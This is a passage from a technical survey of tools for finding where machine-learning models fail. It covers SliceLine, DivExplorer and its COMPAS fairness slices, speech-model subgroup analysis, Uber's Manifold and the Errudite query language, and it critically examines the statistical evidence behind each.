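SliceLine uses these limits to compute the highest score that the slice could have at any permitted size. For example, in the earlier table of 10,000 rows, with a minimum support of 100, a parent might have 600 rows and 60 errors. At best, a slice inside it would contain all 60 errors in 100 rows and score −0.2, so SliceLine can discard everything inside this parent. A parent with 2,000 rows and 200 errors has the same error rate, but a slice inside it could consist of only those 200 errors and score 6.1, so SliceLine has to keep searching there. If the slice's other parent has only 80 errors, the highest possible score drops to 1.7, and SliceLine can discard the slice if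 it has already found K slices that score at least 1.7.

The search goes through the lattice one level at a time:

1. SliceLine computes the size, total error and score of every one-condition slice, and drops those that are too small or contain no errors.
2. It forms longer rules by joining pairs of slices that differ in one condition. It removes rules that give a column two values, such as "day and night", and merges duplicates, since several pairs can produce the same rule.
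3. It discards a rule if the rule's maximum possible size is too small, if its maximum possible score is zero or less or can't beat the K best so far, or if an earlier step has already discarded one of its parents.
4. It counts the rows and errors of the remaining slices, updates the list of the K best, and goes on to the next level until no candidates remain.

These bounds get tighter at deeper levels, because longer rules have more parents and the K-th best score can only rise.

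Sagadeeva and Boehm tested the pruning on a dataset of 397 salaries. They doubled both the rows and the columns, which gave every column an exact copy and so created many overlapping slices. They then switched off the rule on missing parents, the score limit, the size limit and the merging of duplicates, one after another. They report that all the pruning rules helped reduce the number of slices. With neither pruning nor merging, the search ran out of memory after four levels. Because they removed the rules cumulatively, the test doesn't show how much each would help on its own.

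Another test varied the minimum support between 0.01% and 10% of the rows. Lowering it hardly changed the best scores, since the score already penalises small slices, but it made the search more than ten times slower on some datasets. The minimum support therefore mainly saves time here.

### The search as matrix multiplication

Counting the rows of thousands of slices one by one is slow, so SliceLine turns the table into a matrix X of zeros and ones, with one column for each value. If the columns stand for day, night, dry and rain, a rainy night photograph becomes (0, 1, 0, 1) and a dry night photograph becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The rule "night and rain" is also (0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying a photograph's entries by the rule's corresponding entries and adding up the products gives the number of conditions the photograph meets, which is 2 for the rainy one and 1 for the dry one. A row belongs to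 a slice when this number equals the number of conditions in the rule.

If S is a matrix with one row for each candidate slice, the product X·Sᵀ gives these counts for all rows and all candidates at once. Counting the rows that match a candidate gives its size, and adding up their errors gives its total error. Machine-learning systems already have fast routines for such products and can spread them over many processors, so SliceLine needs only 200 to 300 lines of code in SystemDS or R.

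The table lists the main datasets and the longest rules for which Sagadeeva and Boehm report a search.

| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Distinct column values | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 32,561 | 14 | 162 | up to 12 |
| KDD98 | 95,412 | 469 | 8,378 | up to 3 |
| Covtype | 581,012 | 54 | 188 | up to 3 |
| USCensus | 2,458,285 | 68 | 378 | up to 4 |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 192,215,183 | 39 | 75,573,541 | up to 6 |

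On Adult, a search of up to three conditions took 5.6 seconds in SystemDS on a server with 112 virtual cores, and no search took more than 68 seconds. The full search ended after 12 levels because no candidates remained. Chung and colleagues reported more than 100 seconds for Slice Finder on the same data with a single worker, but the two searches solve different problems and ran on different machines.

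The Criteo search ran on a cluster and took 42 minutes. Only 209 of the 75.6 million column values were frequent enough to pass the first step. These make about 21,700 pairs, of which pruning left 1,209 to count. The number of candidates then grew at every level, up to 13,248 rules with six conditions, because some columns are strongly correlated and adding a condition on one to a rule that uses another hardly shrinks the slice. On KDD98, Covtype and USCensus, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to cap the length of the rules, either for a similar reason or because too many single values qualified, so the search was exact only for rules up to that length.

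These experiments measure speed and pruning, and the paper doesn't list the slices that SliceLine found. Boehm (2024) gives an example in a note on a software update, *New sliceLineDebug built-in function for usability*. The worst slice in the salary data is male full professors, with an average squared error that corresponds to about 25,600 in salary. These 248 people make up 62% of the original dataset. This slice contains most of the error, but it is too broad for an engineer to learn much about the cause.

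### Divergence

SliceLine works with a single error score for each row. With DivExplorer, the analyst chooses a rate, such as the error rate or the false positive rate, and the tool computes

Δ(S) = f(S) − f(D),

where f(S) is the rate in the slice and f(D) is the rate in the whole dataset. Pastor and colleagues call this difference the divergence. "Night and rain" has a divergence of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 for the error rate.

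To compute the false positive rate, DivExplorer sorts examples into three kinds: negatives that the model labelled positive, negatives that it labelled correctly, and positives, which don't count toward the rate. A standard itemset-mining algorithm already counts the rows in each slice, and DivExplorer adds a tally of each kind. Computing the divergences and their significance therefore took less than 7% of the time needed to find the slices. On an ordinary PC, with a minimum support of 1%, the whole search took under 20 seconds on five of six datasets and under 150 seconds on the sixth.

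The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend within two years. The news organisation ProPublica collected the data, which cover 6,172 defendants after cleaning. Pastor and colleagues treat a high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but got a high score, is 0.088 overall. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who did not get a high score, is 0.698. With a minimum support of 10%, the most divergent slices include these:

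| Rate | Slice | Support | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | aged 25–45, more than 3 prior offences, African-American, male | 0.13 | 0.220 |
| False positive | aged 25–45, more than 3 prior offences, African-American | 0.15 | 0.211 |
| False negative | aged 25–45, less than a week in jail, no prior offences | 0.15 | 0.236 |
| False negative | over 45, Caucasian | 0.10 | 0.231 |
| Error | under 25, less than a week in jail, African-American | 0.10 | 0.098 |

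The choice of rate strongly affects which groups a search finds. Neither of the two slices with the largest excess of false positives is among the top three for overall error rate, so a search that used only the overall error rate could easily miss a group that the system wrongly labels high-risk at more than three times the usual rate.

DivExplorer also reports a t-value for each divergence. Slice Finder's test broke down on three identical errors because their variance was zero. Pastor and colleagues avoid this by starting from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updating it with the data. If a slice has k⁺ errors and k⁻ correct answers, its estimated rate is

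μ = (k⁺ + 1) / (k⁺ + k⁻ + 2),

and the variance of this estimate is

ν = (k⁺ + 1)(k⁻ + 1) / ((k⁺ + k⁻ + 2)² (k⁺ + k⁻ + 3)).

The t-value is the difference between the estimated rates of the slice and the whole dataset, divided by the square root of the sum of their variances. For the slice of three misclassified photographs, the estimated rate is 0.8 instead of 1, and t falls from 96 to 4.3. "Night and rain" gets 7.2, so it now ranks above the three-photograph slice, as it should. But 4.3 still looks like very strong evidence, even though one in a thousand random draws of three photographs would contain only errors.

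The support threshold doesn't fully protect against small numbers either. In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, also from 2021, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis lowered the threshold on the COMPAS data to 1.75%, or about 100 people. The top slice became men under 25 with more than three prior offences, whose false positive rate was 0.68. The slice has over 100 members, but most of them reoffended, and the false positive rate is calculated only from those who didn't. The reported divergence and t-value are consistent with 15 false positives among only 22 such men. A search for extreme false positive rates therefore also needs a minimum number of actual negatives (true negatives plus false positives).

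### Dividing the divergence among the conditions

A long rule leaves open which of its conditions matter. Pastor and colleagues answer this with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the conditions are the players and the divergence is the winnings. The share of a condition c in a slice I is

Σ |J|! (|I| − |J| − 1)! / |I|! × [Δ(J with c) − Δ(J)],

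where |I| and |J| are numbers of conditions and the sum runs over every set J of the other conditions in the rule. This is the average change in divergence when c joins the rule, over all the orders in which one could add the conditions.

The two conditions in "night and rain" can be added in either order. "Night" alone has a divergence of 0.083, and adding it to "rain" raises the divergence from 0.15 to 0.40, a change of 0.25. The share for "night" is the average of 0.083 and 0.25, or 0.167. The same calculation gives "rain" 0.233, and the two shares add up to 0.40. Every shorter rule covers at least as many inputs as the full one, so DivExplorer has already computed the divergences it needs. In the top COMPAS slice for false positives, having more than three prior offences has the largest share, followed by being African-American, while being male contributes little.

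These shares describe how the divergence builds up and don't identify causes. They also depend on which other columns are in the rule. If "rain" and "wipers on" always occurred together and the rule named both, each would get only half the credit. Pastor and colleagues suggest also looking at the shorter rules, and they offer a filter that hides a rule if dropping one of its conditions changes the divergence by no more than a chosen amount. With that amount set to 0.05, the filter reduced the 4,534 slices of the census data to 40. The top remaining slice was married people in professional occupations, with a false positive rate 0.434 above average.

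An extension called global divergence measures the average effect of adding a condition to all the large slices it can join. Pastor and colleagues tested it on an artificial table with ten columns of zeros and ones, in which errors occur only where columns a, b and c are all equal. Knowing only that a = 1 doesn't help predict errors, because b and c may or may not match it. The separate divergences of a, b and c were smaller than those of some irrelevant columns, whose divergences differed from zero only by chance. The global measure clearly identified the three relevant columns. On COMPAS, it ranks being African-American almost as high as having more than three prior offences.

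Adding some conditions to a slice brings it closer to the average, and Pastor and colleagues call these conditions corrective. For example, African-American men have a false positive rate 0.062 above average, but the gap is only 0.009 for those with no prior offences. In the street photographs, "day" is corrective for "rain", so rain is a problem only at night. Finding such conditions requires results for slices that look unremarkable, which a search that stops at the first bad slice doesn't produce.

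### What an exact search guarantees

Pastor and colleagues used the same artificial table to compare DivExplorer with Slice Finder. DivExplorer found the two failing groups, in which a, b and c are all 0 or all 1. With its default settings, Slice Finder returned the six pairs of conditions that partly define these groups, such as a = 0 and b = 0, and stopped. Raising its effect-size threshold to 1.65 made it find the full groups, but a user who doesn't already know the groups wouldn't know to choose that value.

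The DivExplorer paper also reports a study with 35 computer science students. A model was trained on COMPAS data in which the label of everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge had been changed to "reoffends", and the students were asked to name the five groups most affected by the errors. Among students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the altered group or one of its two conditions. So did 37.5% of those who saw explanations from LIME, which concern single predictions, and 20% of those who saw only examples. Most of those who saw Slice Finder's results named only one condition, because the tool had stopped there. Each group had only about nine students, and Slice Finder's default threshold was bound to make it stop before it reached the pair of conditions. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of stopping early than about how the tools compare in general.

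An exact search misses no conjunction of the given column values that meets the minimum support. For SliceLine, exactness also means that no other such slice scores higher than those it returns. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller slices. On the Criteo data, a 1% threshold excludes any slice with fewer than 1.9 million rows, though such a slice could still matter to an advertiser.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out slices that stand out only by chance. An exhaustive search is more likely to find such slices than a search that stops early, because it examines more of them. Neither SliceLine nor DivExplorer corrects for the number of slices it examines, which Slice Finder at least tries to do with alpha-investing. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that a large minimum support, a short list of results and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. This is reasonable for a table with millions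 of rows. But one of the datasets that Pastor and colleagues searched has 1,000 loan applicants, and there a threshold of 1% allows slices of ten people. Measuring the slices again on held-out data is as necessary for these methods as for Slice Finder.

The results of an exact search can also be uninformative. The K best slices may be nearly identical, as the first two COMPAS slices are, and the user may already know about them. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that software of this kind was biased against black people, so the race condition was no surprise, though the combination with age and prior offences adds detail.

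### Ranges of different widths

Both methods need someone to cut numeric columns into ranges beforehand. Finer ranges never hide a divergence completely, because the rate in a wide range is a weighted average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part must diverge at least as much as the whole. But a narrow range may contain too few rows, especially when combined with other conditions. On COMPAS, the false positive rate is 0.219 for people with more than three prior offences and 0.384 for those with more than eight. People under 27 with more than eight prior offences make up only about 1% of the dataset, so a search with a minimum support of 5% can combine the under-27 condition only with the wider range. That combination has a false positive rate of 0.377.

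*A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) lets the search choose among ranges of several widths. Its tool, H-DivExplorer, grows a small decision tree for each numeric column and places the cuts where the rate changes most, subject to a minimum size. It keeps the ranges from every level of the tree, so a rule can combine a wide range in one column with a narrow one in another. In the earlier example of a model that fails on people aged 25 to 34, ranges that began at 20, 30 and 40 split the group in half. The tree would cut first at 34 and then at 24, which recovers the group exactly. The same idea works for nested categories, such as financial managers within managers.

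The table shows the highest false positive divergence that Pastor and colleagues found on COMPAS.

| Minimum support | Ranges set by hand | Narrowest tree ranges only | Tree ranges of all widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.220 | 0.363 | 0.378 |
| 0.025 | 0.292 | 0.590 | 0.621 |
| 0.01 | 0.618 | 0.662 | 0.745 |

At the two higher thresholds, most of the improvement comes from better cuts, and mixing range widths adds little. Mixing widths helped much more on artificial data in which the errors cluster around one point in three dimensions. With a minimum support of 5%, the narrowest ranges gave a divergence of 0.045 on this data and the mixed ones gave 0.229, because a rule could restrict all three columns a little instead of one column a lot. But a search that includes more ranges can never find a lower maximum, so the maximum would rise somewhat even if the extra slices were noise. The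 cuts are also based on the same errors that the divergence measures, which is another reason to check the results on held-out data.

More ranges also mean more slices. To save time, Pastor and colleagues tried combining only ranges that each raise the rate by themselves, or only ranges that each lower it. This made the search 1.4 to 27.6 times faster on average, depending on the dataset, and the highest divergence fell slightly in only four of the cases they tested. But the guarantee is lost, because the faster search can miss a group like the one in the artificial table, where no single condition looks bad.

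### Speech models

Metadata make the same search possible on data that have no columns. A speech model receives only a sound wave, but the recording may come with the speaker's age and gender, and a program can measure its length, silences and speaking rate. *Exploring Subgroup Performance In End-to-End Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2023) applied DivExplorer to 3,793 spoken commands, such as a request to turn on the kitchen lights. The paper also used each command's correct action, object and location as attributes, and searched all slices containing at least 3% of the recordings.

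The large version of wav2vec 2.0 was right on 93.2% of the commands, but on only 74.8% of those from fast-speaking men aged 22 to 40 whose recordings had long silences and whose commands named no location. Comparing models slice by slice also gives a developer choosing an upgrade information that the overall scores don't contain. Koudounas and colleagues found that the large version did better than the smaller one, which was right 91.7% of the time, on 64% of the slices but worse on 32%. On slow-speaking men who asked to activate something, accuracy dropped from 96.8% with the smaller version to 75.8% with the large one. Overall, accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points for women and fell 0.1 for men. Replacing the smaller version with HuBERT, a different model of similar size, raised overall accuracy to 98.4% and improved it on 97% of the slices.

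The recordings came from only ten speakers, though. A slice of slow-speaking men may contain over a hundred recordings but only a few speakers, and most of the recordings may come from one man. The t-test assumes that the recordings are independent, so it can't distinguish a problem with male speech from a problem with one man's speech. To generalise about speakers, an analyst should require a minimum number of speakers in each slice and check the result on new speakers.

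Later work looks at speech models. Koudounas, Pastor and Attanasio, in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, found large performance gaps between slices across four datasets and three tasks, including emotion recognition. Koudounas and Giobergia (2024), in *Houston we have a Divergence*, looked for what makes recordings of NASA's Apollo missions hard to transcribe, using attributes such as noise level and word count. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models*, tried to reduce the gaps and objected that earlier attempts often relied on groups users had picked by hand.

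### Successors and software

Developers often clean or add to their data and then search again. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm (2025), in *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, reuse the results of earlier searches to rule out slices, which makes the new search up to ten times faster than starting again. A later Apache Software Foundation patch cut the time for one such update on the Adult data from 90.4 to 52.2 seconds.

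Other successors use approximate search or apply the size rule in other settings. *Divisi* (2025) uses a fast approximate search to let data scientists interactively explore tables with many columns, re-rank the slices and see how they overlap. In a study with 13 practitioners, it helped them find surprising patterns. *HiBug2* (2025) discards slices with too few examples and searches for the examples that match each longer rule only among those that match its parent rule. The Systematic Weakness Detector runs SliceLine on image attributes produced by a neural network. Researchers are still studying how to choose a minimum support, as the title of *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) indicates. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) covers changes over time within describable groups.

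Both original methods are available as free software. SliceLine is included in SystemDS and is also available as a Python package, DataDome's *Sliceline*, whose version 0.3.1 dates from November 2026. The package takes a table and a list of errors, and an optional compiler makes the search 1.4 to 4.5 times faster. The DivExplorer project offers a Python package and a notebook with worked examples. DivExplorer can also search for groups in which an ordinary column, such as income, has an unusually high or low average, so it can be used on a dataset before anyone has trained a model.

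## Manifold: comparing models to find where they fail

SliceLine and DivExplorer use formulas to decide which slices to report. A person can also choose slices by looking at plots of the errors. *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for this, developed at Uber. The tool compares several models on the same examples. It needs only the inputs, the right answers and each model's outputs, so the models can be of any type.

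The user inspects the plots and selects a group of examples. They then look for features (the attributes a model receives as inputs) that might explain the models' behaviour on that group, and finally refine the models.

### Selecting examples from a plot

Manifold draws scatterplots for pairs of models, with one point for each example. If the models predict a number, a point's horizontal position is the first model's error (its prediction minus the true value), and its vertical position is the second model's error. Both models overestimated the true value for points in the upper right and underestimated it for points in the lower left. In the other two quadrants, one model overestimated and the other underestimated.

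If the models choose among classes, each pair of models gets one plot per class. Suppose the models guess who wrote a passage, and the plot is for H. P. Lovecraft. A point is in the right half if the first model chose Lovecraft, and in the upper half if the second did. Its distance from the centre reflects the models' confidence. Passages by Lovecraft are blue and all others are red. A red point in the lower right is a passage that only the first model wrongly attributed to Lovecraft, and a red point in the upper right is one that both models wrongly attributed to him. In the lower left, both models chose someone else, but not necessarily the same person.

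The user can select a whole quadrant or draw a loop around any cluster of points.

These comparisons require models that do the same task and give outputs in the same format. Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues (2025), in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*, add that the comparison needs a rule for when two outputs agree. For models that draw boxes around objects, the rule sets how much the boxes must overlap. If it requires too much overlap, two models that found the same object will appear to disagree.

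### Comparing the features of two groups

Manifold then compares the selected examples with another group, one feature at a time. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(v) log₂(P(v) / Q(v)),

where P(v) and Q(v) are the shares of the two groups that have the value v, and the sum runs over all values of the feature. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. Features with a high divergence go to the top of the list. For text, the user can instead sort words by how often they occur in the selection, or by how much their frequency differs between groups.

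In the invented street photographs, 50% of the misclassified images and 17% of the correctly classified images show rain, a divergence of 0.42 bits. For night, the shares are 55% and 27%, a divergence of 0.25 bits. An engineer would see that rain and night both matter, but not that 40 of the 100 errors are images of rain at night. This view would show almost nothing in the artificial table used to test DivExplorer, where no single column predicts the errors.

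The ranking also favours features with many values. In a random sample of 100 examples from a large dataset, a feature with 24 equally common values will diverge from the whole dataset by about 0.17 bits on average, compared with 0.007 bits for a feature with two equally common values.

As with Slice Finder's rules, the results are useful only if the user knows what the features mean.

### Predicting bicycle rentals

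In one of the paper's two worked examples, an analyst built models to predict hourly bicycle rentals. She first removed the counts of casual and registered renters, which add up to the total being predicted, and then trained five common models with default settings. The models were scored by root mean squared logarithmic error, which measures error in proportion to the true number. The two best models, which both combine many decision trees, scored 0.357 and 0.364. The other three scored between 0.731 and 1.159.

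On the plot of the two best models, she selected the examples for which both predicted too many rentals and those for which both predicted too few. The hour, temperature and wind speed differed most between these groups, while the month, weather and season differed little. She then made new features by replacing each value with the difference between the two groups at that value. For example, 5 p.m. became 103 and 6 a.m. became −69, and the signs indicate which way the models tended to err at those hours. With these features, she trained a stacked model, which learns to correct the errors of earlier models, and the score improved to 0.341.

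This gain is small, since lowering the score from 0.357 to 0.341 reduces the typical prediction error from a factor of about 1.43 to about 1.41. It is also unclear how much the selection contributed, because the final model both combined earlier models and used the new features. Combining models often helps by itself, so a better test would have compared the final model with a stacked model that lacked the new features.

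The two groups can't serve as slices for sorting new inputs, because an analyst must know the true number of rentals to tell that both models predicted too many. To get a slice, the analyst would have had to turn the differences in features into a rule, such as "5 p.m. and warm", and measure the error on the examples that match it.

In the other example, twelve models predicted whether Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley or Lovecraft wrote an excerpt from a horror story. A data scientist looked at where two of the models disagreed, selecting excerpts that a neural network had confidently but wrongly attributed to Lovecraft and that a simpler model, based on word counts, had classified correctly. The most frequent word in them was "old", which is also common in the Lovecraft excerpts. A possible fix was to remove the word or give it less weight, but the example doesn't include a retrained model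 to show whether that would help.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the plots to choose models to combine. Their complementarity score is the number of examples in the two disagreement quadrants minus the number in the two agreement quadrants, divided by the total. The score ignores which model is right, so a model that is nearly always wrong would score as highly complementary to a good one.

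### How strong the evidence is

Zhang and colleagues interviewed ten Uber researchers, data scientists and engineers who had been involved in the project and used the tool. The interviewees liked seeing two models in one plot and being able to trace a problem to particular features, though two found the negative half of the axes confusing at first. The interviews show that practitioners found the tool useful, but not whether the groups people selected were real failure modes or whether people would have found them as easily without the tool.

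Panavas and colleagues ran a controlled study of a related tool, SetMLVis, which groups detected objects by which models found them. Eight graduate students did five tasks with SetMLVis and with FiftyOne, an established tool that lacks this grouping. They completed 35 of 40 tasks with SetMLVis and 26 of 40 with FiftyOne. All eight could describe a pattern in one model's false detections when using SetMLVis, compared with four when using FiftyOne. But the test used just six images, and a pattern needed only three examples to count as correct. The study supports using grouping by agreement to find examples quickly, but it doesn't show that the patterns people find this way hold on new images.

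### What disagreement reveals

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so comparing models can find errors without knowing the right answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, ran 11 image classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs. For each pair of classifiers, they picked 30 photographs on which both were confident but gave very different answers. Five graduate students then labelled the 1,650 selected photographs. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of them and neither was right on 13.6%, so about two-thirds exposed an error. Both were right on the rest, which can happen when a photograph contains several objects. The errors also suggested patterns, such as classifiers inferring a snorkel from an underwater scene.

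Disagreement can't reveal an error that both models make in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

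If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on the false claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of those claims, and disagreement reveals 90% of the better model's errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both models are wrong on about 2.5% of the claims, and disagreement reveals about half of the better model's errors. If the weaker model makes all of the better model's errors, disagreement reveals none of them.

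Models often make the same errors. Two of Wang and colleagues' classifiers gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

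Comparing more models exposes more errors but may not show which answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. So another model was right on at least five-sixths of the questions the best model got wrong. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong option.

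Manifold's users have the recorded answers, so they can see errors that models share as long as they don't look only at disagreements. The bicycle analyst selected shared errors, and all eight students in the SetMLVis study found objects on which all four models failed. But users can learn little about the cause from a shared error alone. The recorded answer may be wrong, or the inputs may lack information that any model would need.

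### Choosing groups by eye

A person selecting examples can use knowledge that isn't in the table. An analyst who sees a cluster of late deliveries might remember a storm that day. The selection also doesn't have to follow a fixed form, such as a conjunction of column values. Zhang and colleagues considered having an algorithm cluster the examples by how well each model did on them, but users had trouble understanding why certain points were grouped together. Early evidence also suggested that features built from small clusters overfit the training data.

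Uber's production version nevertheless adopted clustering. Li (2019), in an article also titled *Manifold*, explains that a plot of every point is too crowded to show clear patterns and makes it hard to compare many models. The tool therefore groups examples with similar losses, and the user chooses which groups to compare.

In one case, Uber Eats had added features to a model of delivery times, with almost no effect on its overall performance. Manifold divided the test data into four clusters. The new model did slightly better only on the cluster that the old model had predicted worst, and Li concludes that the features help with some of the hardest cases. This evidence is weak because Manifold used the losses to form the clusters. Some orders will have had a high loss under the old model partly by chance, so even retraining it without the new features might have reduced the loss on them.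 The team could have checked by describing the cluster in terms of the orders' features and comparing the models on new orders that fit the description.

In another case, Uber's safety team examined trips that a model had classified as safe but that had led to safety incidents. These trips tended to have low values on several features, as did most trips without incidents. The team concluded that the model relied too heavily on those features, and considered training a separate model for trips with low values. This finding is more useful because "low values on these features" is a rule that applies to new trips. *Open Sourcing Manifold, a Visual Debugging Tool for Machine Learning* (Li, 2020) describes a free version that also lets users select examples by feature values, so they can test such a rule directly.

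Selecting by eye has two serious weaknesses. Users can't know what they missed, whereas DivExplorer lists every slice above a minimum size. They also have little protection against chance findings. With twelve models and three authors, the horror-story example has 198 possible plots, and a user can draw any number of loops on each. No correction for multiple testing can account for all the patterns the user glanced at and ignored.

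In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), people explored artificial datasets whose true patterns the researchers knew. Over 60% of the insights they reported were false. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) objects that these participants had no incentive to be cautious and saw no indication of uncertainty. In its own study, people looked at 12, 16 or 20 graphs at once and judged which sales regions were profitable, and their pay depended on their accuracy. Those who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than statistical tests with no correction for multiple comparisons, but worse than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Those who saw only scatterplots of the data did worse than the uncorrected tests. Manifold's plots are closer to these scatterplots, so adding a measure of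 uncertainty would probably help.

People can also misread a group that an algorithm has found. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 people looked at groups of images on which a model did badly and described where it fails. Different people often described the same group differently. Descriptions that fitted more of the images shown were not significantly more likely to be correct when the researchers tested them on other matching images.

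Later tools automate more of the selection. *BehaviorBox* compares two language models by the probability each gives to every word of a text. It uses a neural network to find groups of similar words in context on which one model does better, and a language model to name the groups. It found, for example, that larger models are better at predicting archaic spelling. The researchers still had to correct some labels and discard others. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for image models, lists slices an algorithm has found and lets experts test their own ideas by typing a description.

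## Errudite: defining groups of text by queries

Text doesn't come with columns of attributes, as a table does, so to find out how accurate a model is on questions about people, an engineer first has to write a program that recognises such questions. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that makes this easier by letting the user describe a group of examples in a small query language. The tool finds every matching example, shows how often the model gets them wrong, and can rewrite them all to test what caused the errors.

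Wu and colleagues tested the tool mainly on BiDAF, a question-answering model from *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016). BiDAF takes a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it, and returns a stretch of the paragraph as its answer. The questions come from SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote. BiDAF was among the best models on SQuAD in 2016, when its answer exactly matched one of the recorded answers 68.0% of the time. It has only 2.6 million parameters and is long obsolete, so its error rates are now useful mainly as an example.

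### Labelling errors by hand

When data has no columns, researchers have usually read a sample of the errors and sorted them into types. Wu and colleagues surveyed ten papers that did this. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, averaging 85.5, and often covered less than 5% of the model's errors. Seo and colleagues sorted 50 of BiDAF's errors as follows.

| Error type | Share | BiDAF's answer | Recorded answer |
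|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise boundaries | 50% | 1 to 7 | articles 1 to 7 |
| Complicated or ambiguous syntax | 28% | A piece of paper | his last statement |
| Paraphrase | 14% | three-tier | primary education |
| Outside knowledge needed | 4% | Super Bowl 50 | L |
| Several sentences needed | 2% | a whole sentence | Ethernet attached hosts |
| Faulty preprocessing | 2% | 1641-1679 | 1679 |

The shares are rough because they are based on so few errors. The 14% for paraphrase is seven errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%. The shares also measure only error coverage, so they don't show whether BiDAF does worse on one type of question than on the rest.

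Many errors also fit more than one type. For example, BiDAF answered John Debney when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, Debney arranged the theme in 1996, and Murray Gold provided a new arrangement when the series returned in 2005. The cause may be a distractor, Debney's name, or a failure to connect several sentences. Someone labelling the error by hand has to pick a cause without testing it.

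### The query language

A query starts from targets, which are parts of an example such as the question, the passage, the recorded answer or the model's prediction. The user can also pick out smaller parts, such as the sentence that contains the recorded answer. Attribute extractors compute properties of these targets, such as a question's length or the share of its words that also occur in a given sentence. Operators such as "and", "equals" and "greater than" turn the properties into conditions. For example, `length(q) > 20` selects questions with more than 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks). The cut-off is arbitrary, but anyone who reads the query can see it, whereas people may disagree about which questions are "long".

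Many extractors rely on taggers, standard programs that label the words in a text. One tagger marks parts of speech, another reduces "created" to its basic form "create", and a third recognises entities, such as "Murray Gold" as a person and "2005" as a date. A query can therefore refer to kinds of words as well as particular words.

A condition in Slice Finder compares a column with a fixed value, while a query in Errudite can also compare parts of the same example with each other. For example, one user looked for questions that share many words with a sentence that doesn't contain the answer. This group accounts for about 18% of BiDAF's errors.

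Some queries use only the input, so they also work on new questions. In one example, Wu and colleagues compared a model that answers questions about photographs with a successor that was better at counting. Accuracy rose from 38% to 49% on questions where a noun followed "how many", but by only 3 points where an adjective did, as in "how many brownish". The adjective group is one-fourteenth the size of the noun group, so the model's weakness there would barely affect an overall score.

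### The distractor query

Four of the ten people in Errudite's user study independently suspected that BiDAF usually identifies the right type of answer, but makes mistakes when the text contains other names or numbers of that type. Wu and colleagues wrote a query to test this hypothesis. The table adds the query's conditions one at a time.

| Conditions so far | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
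| The recorded answer is an entity | 80% |
| and the passage has more tokens of that type than the answer does | 79% |
| and the prediction has the same type | 88% |
| and the prediction shares no token with the recorded answer | 0% |

The final group contains 192 errors, or 5.7% of all BiDAF's errors on the validation set. BiDAF does almost as well with potential distractors present (79%) as on all questions with entity answers (80%), so Wu and colleagues conclude that distractors don't make it particularly worse. Someone who looked only at the 192 errors might instead conclude that the hypothesis is right, because in every case the model chose a wrong answer of the right type. The study participants who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after building similar groups.

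The figures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem. A paragraph that contains one date or name often contains others, so questions with distractors may make up most of the entity group. If they made up 90% of it, accuracy on the other 10% would have to be about 89% for the group to average 80%, which is ten points higher than on the questions with distractors. The query also counts a second mention of the right answer as a distractor, which could hide part of the effect.

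The rise to 88% results largely from how the group is defined. A correct prediction consists of the same words as the recorded answer, so it nearly always has the same type. Requiring the types to match therefore removes almost only errors.

This query also cannot flag a question beforehand, because its last two conditions depend on the model's prediction and all its conditions require the recorded answer. As with the bicycle analyst's groups in Manifold, a developer would need a rule that uses only the input, such as "the question starts with 'who' and the passage names at least two people".

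### Removing the distractor

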